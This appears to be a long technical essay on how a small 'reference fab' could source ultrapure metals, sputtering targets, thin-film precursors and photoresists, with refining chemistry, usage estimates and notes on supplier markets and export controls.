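A chipmaker doesn't need 8N copper, and the same patent suggests that a simpler process can reach 6N. The inventors refined 5 kg of 4N copper twice in plain nitric acid and got 3.5 kg. They judged its purity by the residual resistance ratio, which is the metal's resistance at room temperature divided by its resistance at 4.2 kelvin and is higher for purer copper. Theirs was 6,700, within the 6,000 to 10,000 range they give for 6N. The ratio is more sensitive to some impurities than others, so a producer would still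 need a chemical analysis.

Zone refining was slower. The inventors passed a molten zone through 5 kg of copper 20 times in 20 days and reached a ratio of 10,000, compared with 40,000 for the cleaned solution.

Another way to remove silver is a cementation barrier, a layer of copper metal on which dissolved silver deposits while some of the copper dissolves in its place. *Production of ultrahigh purity copper using waste copper nitrate solution* reports that a barrier with more surface area gave purer copper, even though the solution was etching waste. Chloride also removes silver, but some of the chloride can end up in the copper. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2020) found in *Chlorine inclusion mechanism in high purity copper electrorefining from nitric acid system* that more nitric acid reduces this contamination.

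The cell for the reference fab could be tiny. A cathode the size of a postcard would deposit about 14 kg in a year of continuous operation at 100 amperes per square metre and 90% efficiency.

### Melting titanium and tantalum with an electron beam

Titanium and tantalum react with most crucibles when molten, so refiners melt them in a vacuum with an electron beam. The metal drips into a water-cooled copper mould and freezes before it can react with the copper. Volatile impurities evaporate from the molten metal, and the pumps or cold walls capture them.

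If the melt stays well mixed, the share of an impurity that remains is:

C / C₀ = (1 − f)^(α − 1)

When 1% of the metal evaporates, an impurity that evaporates 1,000 times more readily than the metal falls to 0.004% of its original concentration. An impurity that evaporates 10 times more readily falls only to 91%, and one that evaporates less readily than the metal becomes more concentrated.

Tantalum suits this method because it melts at 2,996°C, a temperature at which most other metals evaporate quickly. According to the patent *Tantalum sputtering target and method of manufacture* (2003), the exceptions are niobium, tungsten, molybdenum, uranium and thorium.

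| Impurity | Before melting | After melting |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 344 ppm | 1 ppm |
| Nickel | 223 ppm | 0.13 ppm |
| Chromium | 205 ppm | 0.19 ppm |
| Oxygen | 221 ppm | Below 25 ppm |
| Niobium | 463 ppm | 270 ppm |

Titanium melts at too low a temperature for iron to evaporate from it quickly, so refiners remove the iron before electron-beam melting. *Production of high purity titanium by electrorefining* describes how researchers at Mitsubishi Materials did this by electrorefining titanium in molten salt. With purified salts and nickel equipment, they reduced iron and nickel to about 0.01 ppm each. Electron-beam melting then removed the volatile impurities and produced ingots purer than 6N, excluding gases.

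Osaka Titanium reaches 5N purity without electrorefining. It uses an improved version of the Kroll process, the standard way of making titanium, in which magnesium reacts with titanium tetrachloride. The tetrachloride is a liquid, so a producer can purify it by distillation before the reaction. Vacuum distillation can later remove leftover magnesium from the metal, because magnesium is far more volatile than titanium.

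Industrial furnaces are far larger than the reference fab needs. Materion's *Electron Beam Tolling Service* (2025) describes a furnace with 1,600 kW of beam power that can cast a 2.7-tonne tantalum ingot, enough to supply the fab for about 430 years.

Much smaller furnaces also work. In a laboratory furnace, 20 minutes at 18 kW raised the purity of a 5 cm wide disc of tantalum scrap from 99.8% to 99.96%. The disc weighed at most 0.65 kg, so the process used at least 9 kWh per kilogram. Repeatedly melting purer tantalum powder in another small furnace produced an ingot of about 8 kg that was 99.9998% pure.

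### Iodide refining

Iodide refining removes the tungsten and molybdenum that electron-beam melting leaves in tantalum. The tantalum patent describes a sealed cell with scrap around the wall at 500 to 600°C and a tantalum filament in the middle at 1,000 to 1,200°C. Iodine vapour carries the metal from one to the other:

At the scrap: 2Ta + 5I₂ → 2TaI₅

At the filament: 2TaI₅ → 2Ta + 5I₂

The filament releases the iodine, which returns to the scrap and reacts with more tantalum. Tungsten and molybdenum hardly react with iodine at these temperatures, so they stay behind. Metal oxides also stay behind, which keeps the oxygen content low.

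Four runs each produced 5.0 to 7.8 kg of tantalum in 45 to 79 hours. Refining one batch of scrap reduced its tungsten content about 100,000-fold, from 3% to less than 0.3 ppm. Two or three such runs would yield enough tantalum for one target.

Niobium behaves too much like tantalum for this method to remove it reliably. The inventors removed it earlier in the process, by dissolving potassium fluorotantalate, the salt used to make tantalum, in hot hydrofluoric acid and recrystallising it. Two rounds cut niobium from 4.6 ppm to below 1 ppm. Each batch used about 350 g of salt in a Teflon beaker, enough for 160 g of tantalum.

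Producers therefore already purify these metals in small batches, or could easily do so. Large furnaces save labour and supply other markets, such as tantalum capacitors, but the experiments reached the necessary purity with a few kilograms at a time.

### Turning the metal into a target

Manufacturers still have to turn a pure ingot into a flat plate with small, even crystal grains. Ions dislodge atoms at different rates from grains with different orientations, so large or unevenly arranged grains make the film uneven. *High purity tantalum, products containing the same* (Michaluk and Maguire, 2002) describes tantalum with grains of about 50 µm or less. Umicore's *Ti for Semiconductor Applications* lists an average grain size of 50 µm for its 4N5 titanium and 200 µm for 3N.

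To make tantalum targets, workers forge the ingot to break up its coarse grains, cut it into pieces, and roll them to 10–30% of their original thickness. They then heat the plates so that new, smaller grains form. High purity makes it harder to keep the grains small, because impurities normally slow their growth. *Microstructure, Texture, and Mechanical Properties of 6N Ultra-High-Purity Copper Processed by Cryorolling* (2025) addresses this problem in copper by deforming the metal at very low temperatures.

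Tungsten is too brittle for this treatment when cold, so JX Advanced Metals presses and heats tungsten powder into a solid with at least 99% of full density.

The finished plate needs a backing plate, usually copper or aluminium, to support it and carry away heat. Workers join the two with a layer of indium, which melts at 157°C, or by diffusion bonding, in which they press the plates together while hot until their atoms mix at the boundary. Diffusion bonds withstand more heat. A gap in either kind of bond can make the target overheat.

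Metalworking needs larger machines than the chemistry does. Pressing a whole disc 300 mm across at an assumed 400 megapascals takes 28 meganewtons, equal to the weight of about 2,900 tonnes. Rolling takes much less force because the rolls touch only a narrow strip at a time. If rolls 400 mm across thin the plate by 1 mm in one pass, the strip is about 14 mm wide and the force is 1.7 meganewtons. The machines must be large enough for the target however few targets a plant makes, so a plant supplying the reference fab would leave them idle nearly all year. It could share them with a general metal workshop if it kept other metals from contaminating the surfaces.

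Testing equipment would also stand idle most of the time, because the plant would make only a few ingots a year. ASTM treats each titanium ingot as a separate lot, and a 6N producer has to measure many elements at a few parts per billion. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Routine analysis of 6N high purity copper* (2018) describes a specialised mass spectrometer for this work.

Final machining is spread across more locations than the earlier steps. JX Advanced Metals does its upstream processing at one plant in Japan and machines targets there and in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. The company announced in *Expansion of Processing Capacity for Semiconductor Sputtering Targets* (2026) that it would spend about 4 billion yen to expand processing capacity in South Korea.

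A fab making older chips could do without most of the metalworking that sputtering targets require. Early fabs evaporated aluminium from a heated source in a vacuum and let it condense on the wafers. This method needs pure metal but no target, so the supplier can deliver small pieces of any shape.

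## Precursors for thin films

Sputtered atoms travel in nearly straight lines, so they coat the walls of a deep, narrow hole poorly. Fabs therefore make many of their films from precursor vapours, which can reach every surface inside the hole. For some of these films, the reference fab would need only about 100 g of precursor a year.

### Two ways to grow a film

In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), the vapour flows continuously over a hot wafer and the film grows for as long as the flow lasts. One common precursor is tetraethyl orthosilicate (TEOS), a liquid whose vapour breaks down at about 700°C and leaves silicon dioxide:

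Si(OC₂H₅)₄ → SiO₂ + 4C₂H₄ + 2H₂O

Atomic layer deposition (ALD) splits the reaction into two halves that never happen at the same time. The usual example is aluminium oxide, made from trimethylaluminium (TMA) and water:

2Al(CH₃)₃ + 3H₂O → Al₂O₃ + 6CH₄

The surface of the wafer starts out covered with OH groups, and each cycle has four steps:

1. A pulse of TMA enters. Each molecule reacts with an OH group, gives off methane and stays attached to the surface through the oxygen. TMA doesn't react with itself, so growth stops once the surface is full.
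2. Nitrogen sweeps out the leftover TMA and the methane.
3. A pulse of water replaces the remaining methyl (CH₃) groups with new OH groups, giving off more methane.
4. Nitrogen sweeps out the leftover water, and the surface is ready for the next cycle.

Yuan and Dornfeld (2008), in *Environmental Performance Characterization of Atomic Layer Deposition*, studied a process that added 0.1 nm per cycle, with one-second pulses and five-second purges. At that rate, a 10 nm film takes 100 cycles, or 20 minutes.

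The dose has to be large enough to fill the surface, but anything beyond that is wasted. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding the shortest pulses and purges that still give full growth. Too large a dose can also spoil the process. *Development of an Atomic Layer Deposition System for Deposition of Alumina* (2025) reports on a laboratory machine that at first grew more than 0.15 nm per cycle, even with pulses of 20 milliseconds, the shortest its builders could reliably measure. Surplus vapour was probably staying in the chamber and reacting with the next pulse. The builders put a disc with a quarter-millimetre hole in each supply line, and growth fell to the normal 0.11 nm per cycle.

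### What a precursor has to do

A precursor has to evaporate at a moderate temperature without decomposing, which rules out many simple compounds. Weber, Boysen and colleagues give silver as an example in *Assessing the Environmental Impact of Atomic Layer Deposition (ALD) Processes*. Silver chloride is not volatile enough, and methylsilver is too unstable. Chemists therefore surround the metal atom with larger organic groups, called ligands, that keep the molecules from sticking together or falling apart.

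The precursor must then react completely on the wafer, and its by-products must leave as gases. TMA does this well because its by-product, methane, is inert. Hafnium chloride also works, but it gives off hydrogen chloride, which corrodes equipment, and can leave chlorine in the film.

Limits on impurities depend on the film. Oxygen in a precursor matters little if the film is an oxide, but it raises the resistance of a metal film. Stray metals harm both. An impurity that doesn't evaporate may stay in the container, so Weber and colleagues suggest that 97% purity can be enough for some processes that normally use 99.9%.

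### From raw material to ampoule

Producers make TMA in two steps. Aluminium reacts with chloromethane to form a compound containing both methyl groups and chlorine, and sodium then removes the chlorine as salt. (Weber and colleagues write "chloroform" instead of chloromethane, probably by mistake.) Producers then distil out the TMA, which boils at about 125°C. It catches fire in air, so everything from the reactor to the final container has to be sealed and filled with inert gas.

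Hafnium amides carry hafnium bonded to four nitrogen atoms. To make one, a producer mixes hafnium chloride with a lithium amide, and the two swap partners:

HfCl₄ + 4LiN(CH₃)₂ → Hf[N(CH₃)₂]₄ + 4LiCl

Most precursors come from exchanges of this kind, known as salt metathesis. The lithium chloride is a solid, so the producer can filter it out. The amide decomposes if it gets too hot, so the producer distils it under vacuum. Zirconium amides are made the same way. Both react quickly with moisture, so even the solvents have to be dry.

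TEOS is the easiest of the three. It forms when silicon tetrachloride (STC) reacts with ethanol:

SiCl₄ + 4C₂H₅OH → Si(OC₂H₅)₄ + 4HCl

Tetraethyl orthosilicate (TEOS) is the ethyl silicate that Metkem sold before it made silicon. It is flammable but doesn't ignite by itself, and it reacts only slowly with damp air. Ordinary distillation purifies it. Triethyl borate, the corresponding boron compound, boils about 50°C lower than TEOS, so most of the boron comes off first.

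The last stages are similar for all three. The producer measures trace metals with a mass spectrometer, checks for unwanted organic compounds, and fills an ampoule, a valved steel container that connects directly to the deposition tool. A leaking valve or a damp ampoule can contaminate the purified material.

### How much the reference fab would use

The amount of precursor needed for each wafer is:

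m = A × t × ρ × r / u

Here A is the area of the wafer, t is the thickness of the film, ρ is its density, r is the weight of precursor that makes one gram of film, and u is the utilisation, the share of the precursor that ends up in the film.

Utilisation is the least certain of these. Yuan and Dornfeld calculated that a 30 nm film on a 100 mm wafer took 6.69 mg of TMA, 50.4% of which became film. But a film of that size weighs about 0.7 mg, which accounts for only 1.0 mg, or 15%, of the TMA. In their calculation, each cycle deposits about three times as much aluminium as a 0.1 nm layer contains. The lower figure agrees better with other studies that Weber and colleagues cite, in which utilisation was always below 20%. In one of them, 93% of the TMA was wasted.

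The table assumes 15% utilisation for ALD and 20% for CVD, which is a guess. The thicknesses are also assumptions.

| Precursor | Film | Film per wafer | Precursor per wafer | Reference fab, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMA | 10 nm of aluminium oxide | 0.9 mg | 9 mg | 0.11 kg |
| Hafnium amide | 3 nm of hafnium oxide | 0.9 mg | 10 mg | 0.12 kg |
| TEOS | 3 µm of silicon dioxide | 0.2 g | 3.6 g | 43 kg |

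The TEOS figure could be far too low. Weber and colleagues cite a CVD process for titanium dioxide that used less than 1% of its precursor, and at 1% utilization the fab would need 860 kg of TEOS a year. The ALD figures apply to flat wafers, but memory chips store charge in deep, narrow capacitors. If these gave the wafer 20 times its flat area, the fab would need about 2.5 kg of hafnium amide.

Weber and colleagues describe a three-step laboratory synthesis of a copper precursor that yields about 12 g. The same weight of hafnium amide would last the reference fab more than a month. The synthesis also produces about 420 g of waste, mostly solvent. At that ratio, making a year's supply of hafnium amide for the fab would produce only 4 kg of waste.

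### Whether small production is already normal

Companies routinely make specialised precursors in small quantities. Tri Chemical Laboratories, a Japanese company, makes chemicals in amounts from a few milligrams to several tonnes, according to its *2026 Integrated Report* (2026). One of its plants makes small amounts for research, and another makes volumes of 1 to 10 tonnes. The company had sales of 23.8 billion yen in the year to January 2026, nearly half of them from materials for high-k films, the family of insulators that includes hafnium oxide. Its operating profit was 24.7% of sales. According to its *2025 Integrated Report* (2025), it handled about 2,000 products with 274 employees, or about seven per employee.

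The company says it often has only one competitor for each product because large producers have little interest in products too small to affect their results. High profits and few competitors suggest that something keeps other companies out. Know-how and the effort of winning a chipmaker's approval are more plausible barriers than the cost of large equipment, since the plants are small.

Even these plants are large for the reference fab's needs. One tonne of hafnium amide would supply the fab for about 8,000 years, so the research plant is the closer match. Small producers also depend on large ones for raw materials. Weber and colleagues list TMA and hafnium chloride among the precursors available as bulk chemicals, and most TMA goes to the plastics industry, which uses it to make catalysts. A precursor company can buy bulk TMA and purify it, but an isolated producer would have to make it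 from aluminium and chloromethane.

Suppliers' recent announcements describe where they are building but give no batch sizes. In October 2026 the German company Merck opened a plant in Korea for molybdenum precursors, which chipmakers are starting to use in place of tungsten compounds. *Merck opens new semiconductor materials facility in Korea* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company would not disclose the plant's capacity or cost. The head of its electronics business said customers expect a supplier within an hour's drive. Merck also says its system raises material utilisation to 99%, which probably refers to how much of the solid the tool can draw from its container, not how much ends up on the wafer.

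Air Liquide opened a plant for ALD materials in Taichung in March 2026. Evertiq's *Air Liquide inaugurates advanced materials plant in Taiwan* (2026) calls it the company's first large-scale site of this kind in Taiwan. Tri Chemical Laboratories manufactures in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and is building a joint plant in China. If economies of scale were strong, these companies would gain more by producing at one site and shipping the product, since a year's supply for a fab weighs so little.

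Some production is moving to a larger scale, however. Tri Chemical Laboratories finished a plant at Minami-Alps in March 2025 to make etching gases on a large scale, with automated equipment that needs less labour. The company is also installing equipment there for metal and high-k precursors. Expansion can still be cheap by the standards of the chemical industry. The Shashi's *Concentrating resources on semiconductor materials and doubling high-k ALD capacity (2022)* reports that ADEKA, a Japanese company it describes as the market leader, committed 2 billion yen to double its capacity for high-k materials in Korea. A 10,000-tonne polysilicon plant costs roughly 50 times as much.

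### Where small size still hurts

Qualification means proving to a fab that a new source of material doesn't reduce its yield, and it costs about the same for a gram as for a tonne. Tri Chemical Laboratories expects its Chinese venture to start trial production of high-k materials in 2027, ship from 2028 once customers approve them, and become profitable only in its fourth year.

If qualifying a hafnium amide costs $200,000 (an invented figure), spreading that over ten years of the reference fab's use adds more than $160,000 per kilogram but less than $2 per wafer. Cost per kilogram is therefore misleading for a material used in such small amounts. Testing also uses up product. If each batch needs 10 g for analysis, a 12 g batch leaves only 2 g to sell, so the producer should make a year's supply at once if the compound keeps that long.

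Starting materials can be harder to purify than the precursors made from them. Hafnium chloride often contains iron chloride, which evaporates at nearly the same temperature, so sublimation (turning the solid into vapour and back) separates them poorly. Before sublimation, producers can convert the iron into a less volatile chloride.

Iron in the precursor matters less for thin films than for thick ones. If the hafnium amide contains 1 ppm of iron and the iron deposits in proportion, a 3 nm film leaves about 5 × 10¹⁰ iron atoms on each square centimetre. If those atoms spread through the wafer, their concentration would be slightly below the 10¹² atoms per cubic centimetre that would limit carrier lifetime to 10 microseconds. The same concentration in TEOS would leave nearly 500 times as much iron in a 3 µm film. In practice, less of it would reach the transistors, because fabs deposit much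 of this oxide after the hottest steps.

Hafnium is scarce because it is a by-product of making hafnium-free zirconium for nuclear reactors. World output is on the order of 100 tonnes a year. The reference fab would use about 60 g, roughly the amount in 3 kg of ordinary zirconium, so a producer could easily find enough ore. Separating the two metals is harder and takes many stages because their chemistry is almost identical. For some films, a fab could avoid the problem by using zirconium oxide instead of hafnium oxide. *Atomic Layer Deposition* (Chou, 2025) names both oxides as insulators for advanced chips.

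Safety measures are the other fixed cost. Industry has made TMA for decades, but it has still caused a series of accidents around the world, according to Weber and colleagues. Even a plant making 100 g a year needs trained staff, inert gas and fire protection. Aluminium compounds that don't ignite in air can replace TMA in many processes, but making them takes more synthesis steps and produces more waste. Aluminium chloride is simpler to make, but it is a solid with a high melting point and gives off hydrogen chloride in the deposition tool.

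### What older chips can do without

Most of these difficulties disappear if the fab makes older chip designs. Hafnium oxide became necessary only when gate oxides were so thin that current leaked through them. A 3 nm film of it gives the gate as much control over the transistor as about 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide, but leaks far less. Intel began using such films in 2007. At the 180 nm node, the gate insulator is about 4 nm of silicon dioxide, which a fab grows by heating the wafer in oxygen.

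| Part of the chip | Method in older chips | Precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Gate insulator | Heating the wafer in oxygen or steam | None |
| Gate electrode | Evaporated aluminium, later polysilicon | None, later silane |
| Wiring and barriers | Evaporation or sputtering | None |
| Connections between layers | Sputtered aluminium in wide holes, later tungsten | None, later tungsten hexafluoride |
| Insulation between layers of wiring | CVD | Silane or TEOS |

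A chip with aluminium gates and one layer of wiring needs almost no precursors except the compounds that supply dopants. With several layers of wiring, the fab must also deposit an insulator, because growing oxide from silicon takes enough heat to melt the aluminium, and there is no bare silicon above the wires to oxidise. Using plasma, a fab can deposit oxide from silane or TEOS at about 400°C.

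The fab's polysilicon supplier could provide the silicon tetrachloride (STC) used to make TEOS. Making 43 kg of TEOS takes about 35 kg of STC, and an open-loop polysilicon plant sized for the reference fab discards more than that every day.

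## Photoresists: small volumes and formulation know-how

Silicon, acids and gases are ready to use once they are pure enough, but a photoresist is a mixture that can be very pure and still fail to print a pattern. The reference fab needs a few hundred litres of photoresist a year, which a small workshop could mix, yet only a handful of companies make the most advanced kinds.

### What a photoresist contains

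A fab spins liquid resist onto a wafer, bakes off most of the solvent, and shines light on the film through a patterned plate called a mask. An alkaline developer then dissolves the exposed areas if the resist is positive, whereas the developer for a negative resist dissolves the unexposed areas. The remaining film protects the wafer during etching, and the fab strips it off afterwards.

| Ingredient | What it does | Older resists | Chemically amplified resists |
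|---|---|---|---|
| Resin | Forms the film and withstands etching | Novolac | Polyhydroxystyrene or acrylic polymers |
| Light-sensitive compound | Starts the change in solubility | Diazonaphthoquinone (DNQ) | Photoacid generator |
| Quencher | Neutralises stray acid | None | An organic base |
| Solvent | Lets the resist spread evenly | An organic ester | An organic ester |

Novolac, a resin made from cresol and formaldehyde, dissolves in developer at about 15 nm a second. Adding DNQ slows this to 1 nm a second or less. Light splits nitrogen off the DNQ, and the rest of the molecule reacts with traces of water to form an acid. The film then dissolves at 100 nm a second or more. Each photon changes at most one DNQ molecule, so these resists need a lot of light.

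### How acid multiplies the effect of light

To print smaller features, chipmakers moved from mercury lamps, which give the "g-line" at 436 nm and the "i-line" at 365 nm, to lasers with shorter wavelengths. Krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers work at 248 nm and argon fluoride (ArF) lasers at 193 nm. Novolac and DNQ absorb so much light at 248 nm that little reaches the bottom of the film, and the first light sources at that wavelength were weak. Chemically amplified resists solved both problems with a more transparent resin and a reaction that repeats itself:

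1. A photon strikes a molecule of the photoacid generator, which releases a strong acid.
2. The fab bakes the wafer at roughly 100°C. A hydrogen ion from the acid breaks a protecting group off the resin, and the resin becomes soluble at that point.
3. The reaction gives the hydrogen ion back, and it moves on to the next protecting group. One ion can remove hundreds of them.
4. The quencher neutralises acid that strays into the dark areas, which keeps the edges of the pattern sharp.
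5. The developer dissolves the resin that has lost its protecting groups.

With one common protecting group, the second step is:

R–O–CO₂–C(CH₃)₃ + H⁺ → R–OH + CO₂ + C₄H₈ + H⁺

In extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses 13.5 nm light, each photon knocks an electron out of the resin (Murashige 2023, *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a report for Mizuho Bank). That electron collides with other molecules and frees more electrons, which release acid only after they have slowed down. The acid therefore forms some distance from where the photon landed, which blurs the pattern.

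The smallest feature a lens can print is R = k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects) and k₁ depends on the process. The table uses typical values for each generation, with a dose of 150 millijoules per square centimetre for novolac resists and 30 for the others.

| Light | Resist | k₁ | NA | Smallest feature | Photons per nm² |
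|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g-line, 436 nm | Novolac | 0.8 | 0.4 | 870 nm | 3,300 |
| i-line, 365 nm | Novolac | 0.5 | 0.6 | 300 nm | 2,800 |
| KrF, 248 nm | Amplified | 0.4 | 0.7 | 140 nm | 370 |
| ArF through water, 193 nm | Amplified | 0.3 | 1.35 | 43 nm | 290 |
| EUV, 13.5 nm | Amplified | 0.35 | 0.33 | 14 nm | 20 |

The last column explains much of the difficulty with EUV. A square 10 nm on a side receives about 2,000 photons. If the film absorbs a fifth of them, the number absorbed varies randomly by about 5% from one square to the next, which makes the edges of lines rough. A higher dose reduces the roughness but slows production. A longer bake makes the resist more sensitive but lets the acid spread further. Resist makers call this the trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity.

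### A few hundred litres a year

Li, Lehmann and Greene (2005), in *Evaluation of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size*, found that a fab could coat a wafer evenly with 0.4 to 0.5 ml of a thin resist or 0.9 to 1.0 ml of a thicker one. If the reference fab coats each 200 mm wafer 25 times, using 1 ml each time, it uses 300 litres a year, or 25 litres a month. Memory makers can use far more per coating. TrendForce's *Samsung Cuts Photoresist Usage in 3D NAND Production, Boosting Cost Efficiency* (2024) reports that Samsung cut its use per coating from 7 to 8 ml to 4 to 4.5 ml. At 7.5 ml per coating, the reference fab would still need only about 2,300 litres a year.

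In Semiconductor Engineering's *Improving EUV Process Efficiency*, the lithography specialist Chris Mack estimates that 70 to 90% of the resist dispensed onto a wafer spins off and goes down the drain. For example, a film one micrometre thick on a 200 mm wafer contains the solids from about 0.13 ml of a resist that is a quarter solids, so dispensing 1 ml wastes 87% of it.

World output is also small, although published tonnages are unreliable. Murashige writes that Japan exports 16,000 tonnes of photoresist a year to China, but the customs code behind that figure also covers other photographic chemicals. The silicon area that SEMI reports for 2025 equals about 118 million 300-mm wafers, which would take about 6,000 tonnes of resist at 25 coatings of 2 ml each. EUV resist is a small part of this, about 250 tonnes a year if 300 EUV machines each expose 1,500 wafers a day at 1.5 ml a wafer.

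The number of layers gives a rough idea of demand for the other types. Founder Securities, a Chinese broker, wrote in July 2026 that chips at the 130 to 90 nm nodes have about 20 i-line layers, chips at 65 to 16 nm have 25 to 30 KrF layers, and chips at 7 nm can have more than 35 layers printed with ArF light through water. At 2 ml per coating, a large fab starting 40,000 wafers a month would use about 19 tonnes of i-line resist, 24 to 29 tonnes of KrF resist, or at least 34 tonnes of ArF resist a year.

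Murashige values the market at 230 billion yen, or about $2.1 billion at the 2021 exchange rate. For 6,000 tonnes, that averages about $350 a litre, so the reference fab would pay about $9 a wafer. Advanced resists cost more than this average, and novolac resists cost less.

Economies of scale therefore can't explain why so few companies make advanced resists. According to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026), five companies, four of them Japanese, have about 85% of the world market, and only JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu can mass-produce EUV resist. The plants are not especially expensive either. A Japanese subsidy for chip materials is in principle only for projects of at least 30 billion yen, and Murashige suspects that some resist makers didn't apply because their projects were too small.

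### Why the mixture is hard to copy

The resin is a mixture of chains of different lengths, and long chains dissolve more slowly than short ones. If the speed falls with the square of the length, a batch whose chains are 5% too long dissolves 9% more slowly, and the fab prints lines of the wrong width until it adjusts the exposure dose. Producers control chain length through the reaction's temperature, starting chemicals and duration. They can also dissolve the finished resin and precipitate it in stages to remove chains that are too long or too short.

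Making consistent batches is harder than making one good batch. Murashige explains that the resin and the photoacid generator don't mix evenly at the nanometre scale, which makes it very difficult to keep quality within statistical limits. One solution is to attach the photoacid generator to the resin, but this requires a separate reactor for each ingredient to prevent contamination. Suppliers also have to make more kinds of ingredient, in smaller amounts and under stricter conditions.

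Small volumes make it easier to keep the resin consistent. At 25% solids, 300 litres of novolac resist contains about 75 kg of solids, so the reference fab's supplier could make a whole year's resin in one batch, with no need to match it to another. The mixed resist doesn't keep that long. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) gives high-end resists a shelf life of three to six months. But dry resin generally lasts longer, so the supplier could mix fresh resist from the same batch of resin every few months.

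Metals in a photoresist have to be kept to parts per billion. If a resist with 25% solids contains 10 ppb of iron, a film one micrometre thick leaves about 5 × 10¹⁰ iron atoms on each square centimetre. This is about as much as in the earlier hafnium oxide example, and slightly below the harmful level. Cleaning removes most of the iron before the wafer goes into a furnace, but the fab repeats the coating many times. Producers reduce metals by washing the dissolved resin with pure water and passing it through ion-exchange resins, and neither step needs a large plant.

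Filters then remove particles and lumps of resin. The lumps are soft and can squeeze through pores smaller than themselves, so producers pump the resist through the filter slowly and repeatedly. Amplified resists need clean air at the fab because a few parts per billion of ammonia can neutralise the acid at the surface of the film, a problem novolac resists don't have.

The last difficulty is testing. A resist works only with particular bake, dose and developer settings, so its maker has to test it on the same kind of exposure machine the customer uses. EUV machines cost tens of billions of yen each. Murashige reports that Japanese resist makers had to fly samples to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or IMEC, a Belgian research centre, for testing. A newcomer without a cooperative customer can't run the experiments. For i-line resists, an old exposure machine is enough.

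### TSMC's bad batch

Experienced suppliers also make mistakes. On 19 January 2019 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC discovered that a batch of resist was ruining 12 and 16 nm wafers at its Fab 14B. It noticed the problem only when the yield fell. According to TSMC (2019), one component of the resist had been treated abnormally, which created a foreign polymer.

Scrapping the wafers reduced TSMC's revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. That figure overstates the cost, because the company expected to make up the wafers and the revenue in the next quarter. TSMC reported a loss of 3.4 billion Taiwan dollars, or about $110 million, in its annual report. Afterwards, the company tightened its control of incoming materials and inspected wafers more closely during production.

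A small fab could limit the damage by printing test wafers with each new batch and measuring the lines before using the batch in production. Some faults would still get through. If a bad batch lasted a month, the reference fab could lose 1,000 wafers.

The incident also helps explain why fabs rarely change suppliers. Resist costs an average of $9 a wafer, so even free resist from a new supplier would save little compared with the value of the chips it could ruin.

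### Japan's controls on exports to Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter controls on exports of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimides to South Korea. From 4 July, exporters faced stricter licensing, according to EY (2019). Korean chipmakers depended heavily on Japan for all three materials.

The controls threatened photoresist supply more than they interrupted it. The first shipment Japan approved was of EUV resist, as SemiMedia's *Japan approves export of some semiconductor materials to South Korea* (2019) reported on 8 August. In December, Japan began to allow licences covering three years of photoresist supply, according to Shilov's *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (2019). Makioka and Zhang later found in trade data that exports of hydrogen fluoride to Korea fell sharply, but exports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide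 did not.

Korean companies still tried to replace Japanese resist. ETNews reported in October 2019 that Samsung was rapidly adding suppliers of EUV resist. But Asia Business Daily's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which found that localisation had stagnated and imports from Japan were rising again. When Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* described the replacement of imports as incomplete. In August 2024, JSR (2024) announced that it would build a photoresist plant in Korea, so some of the new local supply will come from a Japanese company.

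This is a weak test of how fast a country can learn to make resist, because Korean fabs could still buy the Japanese product and had little reason to risk their yields on a new one.

### China's progress

China has tried harder and for longer. The table shows estimates of the share of its demand that China meets with its own production. The last row is from *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026), a summary of brokers' research published on the Chinese financial site 中财网.

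| Source | g-line and i-line | KrF | ArF |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, December 2025 | – | About 5% | Almost none |
| TrendForce, March 2026 | Over 20% | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Founder Securities, July 2026 | 20 to 25% | About 3% | Below 1% |
| 中财网, September 2026 | Over 30% | – | Below 1% |

Estimates for KrF differ, but China has clearly made real progress with novolac resists and very little with ArF. It had aimed to make 40% of the resists it uses by 2026, up from about 10% in 2024, but has fallen far short of that in resists for chips.

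Lack of capacity is not the reason. The Chinese company Nata says it can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year, enough for more than 160 reference fabs if they used only ArF resist. Xuzhou B&C began building a supply chain in 2006, from the small molecules that make up the resin to the finished resist, and has supplied JSR since 2012. Twenty years after that work began, its chairman says its KrF and ArF products have passed tests at leading chipmakers and that sales are starting to grow. The company expects to need up to five more years to mass-produce several core materials.

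Chinese fabs are under increasing pressure to switch to local resists. According to 中财网, Japan began reviewing exports of ArF and EUV resist to China case by case at the end of 2025, and approval can take 90 days. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that Japan had announced no official ban. A fab whose resist keeps for three to six months needs careful planning to withstand a 90-day delay. Founder Securities reports that leading Chinese fabs now adjust their processes to suit local resists, which removes one of the main obstacles for a new supplier.

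### Whether fast experiments can replace know-how

Many people in the industry believe that making resists depends on unwritten knowledge that takes newcomers decades to acquire. *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) partly supports this, noting that formulations are proprietary and that performance data are in manufacturers' qualification reports, not in scientific papers. Even academic research can depend on the manufacturers. *Unraveling the Reaction Mechanisms in a Chemically Amplified EUV Photoresist* (2025), for example, studied a model resist that Fujifilm provided.

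Photoresist patents name the ingredients. For example, *KrF photoresist composition and preparation method thereof* describes a resin made from four kinds of building block, which the producer mixes under nitrogen with a photoacid generator, an organic base, a surfactant and a solvent. But a patent can cover a wide range of recipes without identifying the one that works best. The opposing view is that the chemistry is mostly public and a newcomer can find the rest by experiment.

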